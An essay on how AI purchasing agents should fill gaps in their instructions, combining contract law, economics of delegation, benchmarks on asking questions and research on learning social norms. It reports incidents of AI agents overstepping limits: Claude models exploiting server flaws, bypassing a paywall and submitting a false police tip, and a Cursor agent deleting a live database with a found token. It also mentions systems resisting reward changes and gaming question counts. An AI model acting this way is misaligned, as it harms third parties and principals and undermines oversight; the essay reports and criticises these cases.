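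Suppose the rebate is $10 a chair, or $2,000 on the whole order, and the best offer from any other seller is $130 a chair. How strict the duty should be may depend on whether the seller who pays the rebate is also the cheapest.

| Rule | That seller charges $128 | That seller charges $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith between provider and company | Probably no breach | Breach if the provider steered the order to earn the rebate |
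| Loyalty of a human agent | Get informed consent or give up the $2,000 | The same, and the company has also lost $1,000 |
| June 2026 draft of the AI AGENT Act, if it applied | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited |
| Stanford proposal, if it applied | Disclose the rebate | Disclose it and don't steer the order |

The entry for the draft at $128 is based on the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office. It suggests that agents might earn money from affiliate links as long as they don't put their own interests ahead of the user's. Agency law is stricter. Under the third Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work unless the principal has agreed with knowledge of the material facts. This applies even if the principal got a good deal.

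The strict rule seems better for AI agents. The company may have lost money even though it appears to have lost nothing at $128, because a seller who can afford to pay the provider a $10 rebate might otherwise have charged $118. Nobody can observe that price, yet a rule that depends on harm would require the company to prove it. The strict rule also works as a penalty default that pushes the provider to disclose the rebate, and a sentence deep in the terms of service should not count as disclosure.

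### The $1.40 chair

Loyalty, however, favors buying when a seller lists a $140 chair at $1.40 by mistake, because 200 chairs would cost the company $280 instead of $28,000. Riedl and Desai would train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where its actions violate the law, and buying a mispriced chair is not a crime.

The seller may cancel the sale, though. American contract law often allows this when the seller made a serious pricing mistake and the buyer knew or had reason to know of it. The manager wants 200 chairs by Friday, and a reasonable agent would expect the seller to notice the error and cancel, perhaps on Thursday night. Implied authority and the duty of care therefore both count against relying on this offer.

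That argument protects the seller only as long as cancellation is likely. If the seller's warehouse ships automatically and nobody checks the invoices, the company may well keep its cheap chairs, and the agent's duties to its principal no longer give it a reason not to buy them. Good faith doesn't give it one either, because no contract exists when the agent finds the listing. Posner's distinction comes close to describing what is wrong with the purchase, but he was writing about parties who already had a contract.

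The law on mistakes also depends on what the other party knew, which is hard to establish when that party trades through a program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, so the contracts were valid and the exchange was liable for reversing the trades.

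Unlike that program, a language model doesn't follow fixed rules, and nobody who built the purchasing agent thought about this chair. But if the agent writes "probably a misplaced decimal point" in its log and buys 200 of them anyway, the seller will have better evidence than the exchange had.

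## When an agent should ask, stop or decide for itself

Good faith and loyalty limit how an agent may fill a gap, but they don't determine whether the agent should fill it. A purchasing agent with no instruction about warranties can choose for itself, ask the manager, or stop and leave the order unfinished. Economists analyze this choice using the concept of residual control rights.

### Who should hold the right to decide

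In a 1986 article, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership of an asset as holding the residual control rights over it, so the owner of a machine decides how to use it in any situation that no contract covers. They argued that the choice of owner affects how much work people do beforehand, because people expect to bargain later over whatever the contract left open.

Suppose a factory and a freelance designer are developing a chair that needs a mould. The factory could spend $60,000 learning to run the mould well, which would add $100,000 to the project's value. The designer could spend $12,000 worth of time on refinements that would add $20,000. No court could verify either effort, so a contract can't require either. Whoever owns the mould can use it without the other's consent and keeps the full value its own work adds. The other party must bargain for access after doing its work,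 and gets half the value it added.

| Who owns the mould | Factory does its work | Designer does her work | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Yes | No | $40,000 |
| Designer | No | Yes | $8,000 |
| Nobody needs to, because a complete contract covers both efforts | Yes | Yes | $48,000 |

The factory should own the mould, because the contribution it makes outside the written contract is worth more than the other side's. If each side could veto the mould's use, the result would be worse than if either side owned it alone. Each would expect to keep only half of the value it added, so neither would do the work.

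Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the machine equivalent of ownership is a broader reward. Designers of a system that tags photographs for a social network could reward it for accurate tags and also for the network's size, its advertising revenue and its press coverage. An offensive tag would hurt all of these, even if nobody had thought to prohibit it. The broadest such reward would be the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write.

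Grossman and Hart's comparison of what each party contributes beyond the contract's terms is a useful guide to delegation. Their argument about incentives applies only loosely to a purchasing agent, because the agent doesn't work harder when it owns something. The agent may have read three hundred listings and know which sellers can deliver, while the manager knows which of the company's other orders matter. This is a reason to let the agent choose the seller and leave decisions about the other orders to the manager.

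### Approval without knowledge

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss who knows enough about the options picks her own favourite. If she knows nothing, she approves whatever her subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are close enough for the proposal to be better than doing nothing. She has formal authority in both cases, but in the second the subordinate has real authority.

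A boss who is more likely to be informed also gives her subordinate less reason to look for good proposals, because she is more likely to overrule him. Suppose he gains *b* if his proposal goes through, and she overrules him whenever she is informed, which happens with probability *E*. Finding a good proposal is then worth (1 − *E*) × *b* to him, or $20 if *b* is $100 and *E* is 80%. The boss can therefore get better proposals by staying uninformed.

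Expecting to be overruled probably doesn't make present AI agents investigate less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility for strongly strategic systems, and add that such a system might also choose what to tell people based on what those people could do with the information. The more immediate problem is that managers may approve actions without enough information to judge them. If a manager sees only "Cancel order 4471 to free a delivery slot?" and clicks "approve", the agent has made the decision, although the log will record that a person did.

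Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how people use their formal authority over Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action. Those with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

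Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that many of these users knew something the agent didn't. The figures for business customers' agents are less reassuring. A person had some involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving each step is less practical.

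### Renegotiation

Parties can change a contract that no longer suits them, but one of them may exploit the other's lack of alternatives. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen had signed on in San Francisco for a salmon season at $50 or $60 each plus a payment per fish. Once in Alaska, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company's superintendent could not replace them and agreed, but the company later refused to pay the increase. A federal appeals court sided with the company because the men had promised nothing beyond the work they already owed.

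Economists call this danger hold-up. The original contract affects the danger because its terms still apply if renegotiation fails. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers may face a similar problem if a powerful system resists changes to its reward and people have to "buy out" the old reward. A system that is uncertain about its reward might resist less because it can use human corrections.

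An agent that asks about a warranty is also renegotiating, in a small way. Today's purchasing agents don't hold out for more pay, but what they do before asking determines which options the manager still has. If the agent warns on Wednesday that suppliers are running short, the manager can relax the deadline or rent chairs. If it cancels another order and only then asks whether that was all right, the manager may have to negotiate with a supplier that has already resold the goods.

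Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a system's willingness to ask might indicate how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system loses more by being overruled. They warn that a system could easily exploit a simple count of questions by asking only when it expects agreement.

### Gaps that a court may refuse to fill

Some contract scholars think courts should fill fewer gaps. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a shop's lease allowed the tenant to renew for five years at a rent "to be agreed upon". The landlord asked for $900 a month, and the tenant's appraiser put the market rent at about $545. New York's highest court refused to set the rent, because the lease contained neither a rent for the renewal nor a method for finding one.

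Robert Scott, whose work with Charles Goetz helped found the majoritarian theory of defaults, later defended this kind of restraint, known as formalism. He argued that businesses often leave terms open deliberately and rely on reciprocity and repeat dealing to settle them. A court has less information than the parties had and may get the term wrong. Enforcing broad standards can also disrupt the informal arrangement the parties preferred.

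In 2004, Omri Ben-Shahar proposed that when parties knowingly leave an issue unresolved, courts let either party enforce the deal on the terms most favourable to the other, within a reasonable range. This is a middle course between choosing a compromise and refusing to enforce anything. In the delicatessen's case, the tenant could have stayed by paying the highest reasonable rent, and the landlord could have held the tenant to the lease at the lowest.

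Refusing to fill a gap can leave one party worse off. The delicatessen lost its right to renew, and an AI agent that stops work leaves the company without chairs. The formalist argument is most persuasive for unresolved disagreements, such as the one between finance and facilities over how durable the chairs should be. An agent that finds such a disagreement should report it. If finance insists on buying today, Ben-Shahar's idea suggests buying chairs durable enough for facilities to accept.

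### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *k* the cost of interrupting the principal, including any delay. Deciding alone costs *p* × *L* on average. If the principal knows the answer, asking costs *k*. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L > k

Suppose an interruption costs $5. If acting without asking carries a 10% chance of losing $200, the expected loss is $20, so the agent should ask. If the possible loss is only $20, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should go ahead. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, applied similar reasoning in 1999 to a program that read email and helped schedule meetings. The program acted, opened a dialogue or did nothing, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted help.

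An agent can put several questions into one message. Three gaps that each carry a 10% chance of a $20 loss have a combined expected cost of $6, which narrowly justifies a $5 interruption. One gap alone, with an expected cost of $2, would not.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority affects the calculation too. If the principal would correct only a fraction *q* of the agent's wrong guesses, asking is worth *p* × *q* × *L*. A manager who approves almost everything might catch one error in five. The question about the $200 loss would then be worth $4, less than the interruption costs. The agent could make the question worth asking by giving the manager enough information to disagree. Frequent trivial questions lower *q*, because people learn to approve without reading.

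A third option is to stop. This is the natural choice when nobody is available to answer and a wrong guess would do more harm than leaving the task undone. As with default rules, the comparison should include harm to outsiders.

### Irreversible acts and misjudged confidence

A wrong guess loses the full $200 only if nobody can repair the mistake. Now suppose the principal has a 90% chance of noticing it in time and can then reverse it for $10. The average loss from a wrong guess falls to $29, which is 90% of $10 plus 10% of $200. A 10% chance of guessing wrong then has an expected cost of only $2.90, so the agent no longer needs to ask. If the act is reversible, the agent can also ask afterwards, when it may know more.

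Irreversible acts also make the rule harder to apply, because the agent needs more precise estimates as the stakes rise. If an interruption costs $5, the agent should ask about a $200 loss when its chance of being wrong exceeds 2.5%. For an irreversible loss of $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The agent would have to distinguish a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 20,000, and there is little reason to trust anyone's estimate to that precision. For large irreversible losses, a fixed requirement to ask is therefore safer than the agent's own calculation.

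Overconfidence can make calculating whether to ask worse than not calculating at all. An agent might face 100 gaps with $200 at stake in each. It believes that its chance of error is always 1%, so it never asks. That estimate is right for 90 of the gaps, but the true chance in the other ten is 20%.

| Policy | Expected cost over 100 gaps |
|---|---|
| Never ask, as the agent's estimates recommend | $580 |
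| Ask every time | $500 |
| Ask only about the ten risky gaps | $230 |

Asking every time is tedious, but here it is still better than relying on the agent's estimates. The best policy requires the agent to recognise the ten risky gaps. An agent that overlooks a gap acts as though its chance of error were zero, so the rule can't help until the agent notices that something is missing.

### Whether agents notice and ask

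Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested part of this ability in *QuestBench* (2025). Each of their logic, planning and arithmetic problems lacked one fact, and a model had to pick the question whose answer would supply it. Leading models did well on the arithmetic problems but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on the logic and planning problems. Models sometimes failed to pick the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the same problem.

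In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewrote detailed bug reports as vague ones, then had programming agents fix the bugs with access to a simulated user who knew the missing details. Talking to this user improved performance by up to 74% over working from the vague report alone. Without encouragement, however, the agents mostly didn't ask, and they had trouble telling vague reports from complete ones.

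In *UserBench* (2025), Cheng Qian and colleagues gave models an even harder task: planning trips for simulated users who began with vague wishes and revealed their preferences gradually, often indirectly. On average, the models' answers satisfied all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

Today's models are much stronger, so these percentages are probably out of date. But models may still be better at solving a problem than at noticing what is missing from it. The 2026 models that Sajja and colleagues tested in catering negotiations seldom raised contingencies unprompted, which is consistent with this gap.

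Figures from actual use are more encouraging. In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The company says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. The most common reasons for stopping were as follows:

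| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The rule would recommend asking more often on harder tasks if those tasks bring more chances to guess wrong. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features may influence the results. Claude also did the classifying. A stronger test would track the choices the agent made without asking and count how many the user later reversed.

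Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in the sample. The company could see those actions only one at a time, so the figures don't show whether the agents had asked first.

### Working around a restriction

Evidence from real websites is less reassuring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

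Most of this behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the company uses the word for cases where Claude can't complete a task as given and gets around a restriction when it should stop. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary, describes a model that needed a scientific tool hosted by a university. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in the server to run its calculation there.

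The best-known case did involve a gap. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes its instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a made-up tip. It wrote that it had seen someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

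In an automated test, there may be nobody available to answer a question. But the model would have lost almost nothing by stopping, because it could have moved on to another random page. Any real chance of misleading a murder investigation was too high by comparison, so under the rule the model clearly should have stopped, even though its instructions didn't make that clear.

Restrictions on data are different, because the site's owner has already said what is allowed. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a later case, in which Claude obtained a token and queried a dashboard of aggregate vote counts that are normally for sale. Claude's instructions may not have covered what to do about a fee, but the site clearly charged one. An agent that meets a barrier should think it more likely that somebody will object if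 it goes further.

According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks clearer tasks, with explicit targets and permitted actions, might have prevented some of these failures. Anthropic acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on further training and automated filters.

### The PocketOS deletion

Clearer instructions are no guarantee either. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of an incident that the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026. A programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Using an access token it found in an unrelated file,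 it sent a single request that deleted the live database and the backups stored alongside it within nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it should have asked. It cited two rules. One, in capital letters, was never to guess. The other was not to run destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user explicitly requested them.

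If the account is accurate, the agent broke an express term, the rule against guessing. It is less certain that the agent broke the Git rule, because a request to Railway isn't a Git command. Read literally, that rule left a gap, which the agent filled badly, since anyone who understood the rule's purpose would have applied it to deleting a database.

The agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. Breunig (2026) writes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model can produce a confession from the rules in its prompt and the record of what went wrong, whatever caused the original choice. Crane says separately that the rules are consistent with Cursor's published prompt and PocketOS's own project settings, which supports the claim that they existed.

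Crane concludes that vendors should build the protection into the systems that carry out an agent's requests, for example by limiting tokens to particular operations and requiring confirmations that an agent cannot complete. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data, and quotes the company's admission that deletions through this route had previously been immediate and irreversible. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers can now reverse them within 48 hours. This change lowers *L* for every agent that guesses wrong, including one that ignores its instructions.

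Railway also allows only humans to run its command for deleting individual files. This design reserves a control right for humans, but it works only if the software detects that an agent is calling the command.

### The conflicting order

In the chair example, meeting Friday's deadline means cancelling another of the company's orders with the same supplier, say for desks. The agent estimates a 30% chance that the company would rather keep the desks. In that case, cancelling them would cost $4,000 in fees and delay. If the company would rather have the chairs on time, missing the deadline would cost $1,000 in rented furniture.

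| Action | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the desks and buy the chairs | 30% | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| Keep the desks and miss Friday | 70% | $1,000 | $700 |
| Ask | – | – | $5 |

The agent should ask. Cancelling without asking would be cheaper only if the agent were more than 99.8% sure that the company would give up the desks. It should tell the manager which desks it would cancel, who ordered them, the cancellation fee and the cost of late chairs, so that the manager can make an informed decision. If another department ordered the desks, the manager may have no right to cancel them, and the agent should ask that department too. Meanwhile, the agent can ask the supplier to hold the delivery slot, or to confirm whether it would reinstate a cancelled order.

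If nobody replies before the supplier's cut-off, the agent should leave the desks alone and report that the chairs will be late. The figures in the table favour this choice unless the agent puts the chance of an objection below 20%. At 10%, for example, cancelling would cost $400 on average and waiting $900. The agent should still wait, because an order for chairs gives it no implied authority to cancel the desks, even if it thinks an objection is unlikely.

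## How an agent can learn which norms a community enforces

The manager can settle a question about the company's own desks, but other gaps depend on what people outside the company will accept. One site in the chair example forbids automated purchases, and its owner could object to an agent buying there even if the manager approved. To predict such objections, an agent needs to know which norms people enforce, and these may differ from their written rules.

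### How ordinary people keep a norm in force

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked how a community could keep order if no police force or court could impose penalties. They answered that a classification institution, such as the elders of a village, a merchants' guild or a supreme court, could publicly classify acts as wrongful or not wrongful, and ordinary members could punish wrongdoers, for example by criticising them or refusing to deal with them. If most people then avoid the wrongful acts most of the time, the group has a normative social order.

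Their model has two buyers who regularly pay a seller in advance. Suppose that each pays $100 a month, that delivery costs the seller $55, and that the seller values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $55. If only that buyer stays away the following month, the seller loses a profit of $45, worth $40.50 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses $81, and cheating doesn't pay. In general, one boycotter is too few and two are enough when

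δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

where P is the price, c is the cost of delivery and δ is the present value of a dollar next month. At a price of $100, this means a delivery cost between about $47 and $64.

The buyers can coordinate a boycott only if they agree on which deliveries are wrongful. Each has private standards that the other cannot reproduce. One may need the goods within a day, while the other hardly cares when they arrive. They therefore need a source that both can consult.

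Buyers also need a reason to punish wrongs done to someone else. In the model, a buyer who doesn't join a boycott reveals that the common classification no longer suits her. The other buyer then gives up on it too, and the seller can cheat them both. A buyer is better off missing one month's purchases to prevent this, as long as the classification covers enough of the deliveries that she herself considers wrongful.

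Hadfield and Weingast use this incentive to explain features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. A classification institution will keep its supporters only if its rules are general enough to cover all of them and stable enough to be worth defending. It should also give one clear answer in each case, be independent of the parties and hear about their circumstances. Their proof covers a simplified market in which both buyers can consult the classification freely and always read it the same way. The claims about independence and open hearings are conjectures that go beyond the proof.

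### Predicting criticism instead of storing values

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield build on this theory to propose that a robot should predict what its community will condemn instead of storing a list of values. If the prediction is difficult, the robot could consult a classification institution, as people consult lawyers and courts.

Children seem to learn to make such predictions as a general skill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite experiments in which very young children spontaneously criticised someone for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they had just learned. Between two and three, children also learn that a rule can apply in one context and not another.

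An agent could not learn which norms a community enforces from individuals' preferences alone. Suppose everyone in an office would rather not wear a tie, but each person expects the others to criticise anyone who comes without one. A newcomer who relied on a survey of preferences would come without a tie and be criticised. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that people's preferences among such acts partly result from the reactions they expect, so an explanation of norms cannot start with preferences.

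This is a good argument against adding up what individuals want. It doesn't rule out learning norms by asking individuals, because a better survey could ask the office workers what they expect their colleagues to criticise.

### Rules that seem pointless

Some of the norms a group enforces have no obvious use. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) cites ethnographers' account of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

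An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching the Awá might leave out the smoke and the dark feathers, since a cold arrow also works. But the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. These practices are rules, so a system that ignored them would break the community's norms even if its arrows worked well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't, although a silly rule may mean a great deal to the people who follow it. They argue that silly rules help members of a group learn whether others will still punish serious wrongs. Members need to know this, and waiting for a serious wrong to find out is risky. A dress code lets them observe one another's willingness to punish much more often. If nine in ten encounters involve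 silly rules, members get ten observations for every encounter that involves an important rule.

They tested this with simulated groups of 100 members. In an important encounter, a member gains 1 if the bystander is someone who punishes violations and loses 1 otherwise, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish violations. Members leave when they come to believe that share is too low.

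| Situation | Punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate of 60% | Effect of many cheap silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | High, as if from 50 observations | The rules are only a cost |
| False alarm | 60% | Low, as if from two observations | More groups survive |
| Real decline | 40% | Low, as if from two observations | Groups break up sooner |

A false alarm is dangerous because one meeting with a non-punisher cuts a weakly held estimate of the share of punishers from 60% to 40%, which is below the break-even point. With silly rules in nine out of ten encounters, about three-quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. In a real decline, breaking up quickly is an advantage because membership has become harmful. These benefits depend on silly rules barely reducing members' payoffs. Among stable groups, a reduction of only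 0.02 per encounter made those with the most silly rules collapse rapidly.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an early version of an article that Köster and co-authors published in 2022, describes a related experiment with agents that learned by trial and error. The agents foraged for berries. One kind was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, which made the harm hard to trace. The agents learned to avoid the poison better when others punished anyone who ate it, and better still when others also punished eating a harmless berry, because the extra taboo gave them more practice at enforcement. The designers chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't explain how a group comes to have taboos or an incentive to enforce them.

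An agent that doesn't distinguish important rules from silly ones is likely to make two mistakes, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It will expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as rules against dangerous driving. And if following every rule becomes too burdensome, it will cut back on all of them equally instead of giving up the silly ones first.

### The Normative Modules architecture

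The early work used simple simulated agents. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, built an agent on a language model, GPT-4, and gave it an extra component for working out whose rules a community follows. The agent arrives in a farming village where it can harvest up to five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everybody should harvest, and the villagers may criticise one another's choices. The agent then goes through four steps:

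1. The language model proposes a candidate action, such as harvesting bananas.
2. The module asks the model whether the community will criticise that action, and whether each chieftain would.
3. It gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the community's.
4. The agent chooses an action, counting the criticism it expects as a cost.

The third step uses the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. In its standard form, all sources start with the same weight, and each loses a fixed fraction of its weight whenever it makes a wrong prediction. Suppose the fraction is half, and one chieftain calls for apples, another for bananas and a third for peaches. The villagers follow the apple chieftain, but the newcomer doesn't know this. For each fruit, it adds up the weights of the chieftains who predict criticism, then picks the fruit with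 the lowest total, choosing at random if there is a tie.

| Round | Weights of the apple, banana and peach chieftains | Share predicting criticism of apples, bananas and peaches | Newcomer's choice | Villagers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 67%, 67%, 67% | Bananas | Criticism |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 60%, 80%, 60% | Peaches | Criticism |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 75%, 75% | Apples | None |
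| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 33%, 83%, 83% | Apples | None |

With this halving rule, the weighted vote makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes, where n is the number of sources and m is the number of mistakes the best source makes. With three chieftains, one of whom is never wrong, the vote makes at most three mistakes. The guarantee is useful only if some source is nearly always right about what the community will criticise.

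In the first experiment, the village had a single chieftain, but the villagers all harvested a different fruit from the one the chieftain ordered and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one villager, the agent with the module often obeyed the chieftain by mistake, especially when there were more kinds of fruit. With five villagers, it almost entirely stopped obeying, while an agent without the module still obeyed much of the time.

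In the second experiment, several chieftains competed, and all the villagers followed the same one. In every version of the village, the agent with the module harvested the fruit called for by this chieftain at least 90% of the time. Without the module, the agent often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

This was a small demonstration with scripted villagers, one language model and only three runs of each version. Sarkar and colleagues told the agents that the village would do better if everyone harvested the same crop, but they didn't build that benefit into the game. The villagers' criticism also gave the agent a lot of help. One villager, for example, complained of the agent's "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", which named the authority the agent was supposed to discover.

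### Learning a norm from silence

People often punish a breach without explaining it, for example by not replying. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could learn a norm from such punishment. A small model, the newcomer, answered difficult exam questions. It could improve its answers by debating them with two other models, but the two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule. Otherwise they replied "No response."

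The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that the newcomer could not already know them from training. Even with a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet, a newcomer that had only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rules, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

Wynn and colleagues then added modules that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. Some modules imitated examples or wrote down a rule before editing, while others compared accepted with rejected messages or tried to infer what the other debaters believed. The modules helped considerably, but how much depended on the kind of rule and the model they ran on.

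In a harder test, the other debaters had personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these along with the norm. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the module's written version also required a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The modules that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, although those that took rejections into account copied somewhat fewer.

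Children copy unnecessary actions too, but they do so less when they lose something by it. To see if the same was true of the models, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the debaters habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Nearly all the modules did much worse, both on the questions and at following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the models powering the modules, both scores fell by more than half.

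Because the rules were meaningless, the study probably underestimates how well an agent would handle familiar norms. A purchasing agent can guess why a shop might object to a false address, but nobody could guess a rule involving "brimble". The failure to separate rules from habits still matters, because every company has customs an outsider couldn't predict. An agent could drop one habit at a time and see whether anyone objects, but outside a laboratory each trial could offend somebody.

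### What models know from text, and about whom

Language models can also learn norms from what people have written about those norms. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate some of these combinations were, from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Three later models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each did better than at least 96% of the participants.

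The comparison favours the models because they were predicting an average, while each participant gave a personal opinion, which can differ from the average. Still, GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation in the ratings. Its largest errors were odd. For example, it predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but people gave it 7.7. As in Arbel and Hoffman's masking experiment, the models tended to make the same errors.

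All the participants were American, and the models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at only 43% to 49% of their measured size.

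They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic survey, and no model recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

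When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, the models' answers were closest to their own descriptions of US norms in three cases out of four, and second closest in the other. An agent told to "be polite to the supplier" may therefore apply roughly American manners to a supplier in Algeria. Even if the agent describes a real norm accurately, it may be wrong about whether this supplier holds it.

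Written sources also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* notes that children's stories, which researchers have used to teach machines norms, may preserve ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that a model trained to use judgement should, in principle, cope with change better than one that follows fixed rules. But an agent with good judgement still needs recent evidence about the people it deals with, and the survey and the debate experiment both give reasons to doubt that it will interpret that evidence correctly.

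### Unjust norms and divided communities

Hadfield and Weingast's model explains how a group keeps a norm in force, whether or not the norm is just. They make this point by adding a third buyer, a peasant, to two buyers who belong to an elite. If a boycott by the elite is enough to deter the seller, the common classification need not protect the peasant, and the seller can cheat him without anyone objecting.

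If a community doesn't punish people for cheating peasants, an agent that learned norms only from punishment would conclude that cheating them is acceptable. If the elite punished anyone who treated peasants as equals, the agent would also learn to discriminate against peasants. This is a serious objection to relying on predicted criticism alone, because the people who most need protection may be those whose complaints have the least influence.

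One reply is that predicting a punishment doesn't commit an agent to avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose treating expected condemnation only as a loss, which other considerations could outweigh. But those considerations would have to come from somewhere other than the community's enforcement, such as the law, the developer's fixed rules or the principal's conscience. Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator inspired the proposal, distinguished avoiding blame from avoiding conduct that deserves blame, and a module that predicts criticism covers only the first.

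Communities also overlap. A single purchase may involve the customs of the buyer's company, the seller's trade and two countries. In the fruit experiments, all the villagers agreed, so the agent could discover a single authority. If half of them had followed one chieftain and half another, neither chieftain would have been a reliable guide to criticism, and the weighted majority guarantee would have been very weak.

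The algorithm would then favour whichever side criticised more often. Online, someone with an interest in the outcome could run hundreds of accounts that complain about a rival's customers. Even honest criticism shows only which authority people support, and an authority can have wide support without having the right to decide.

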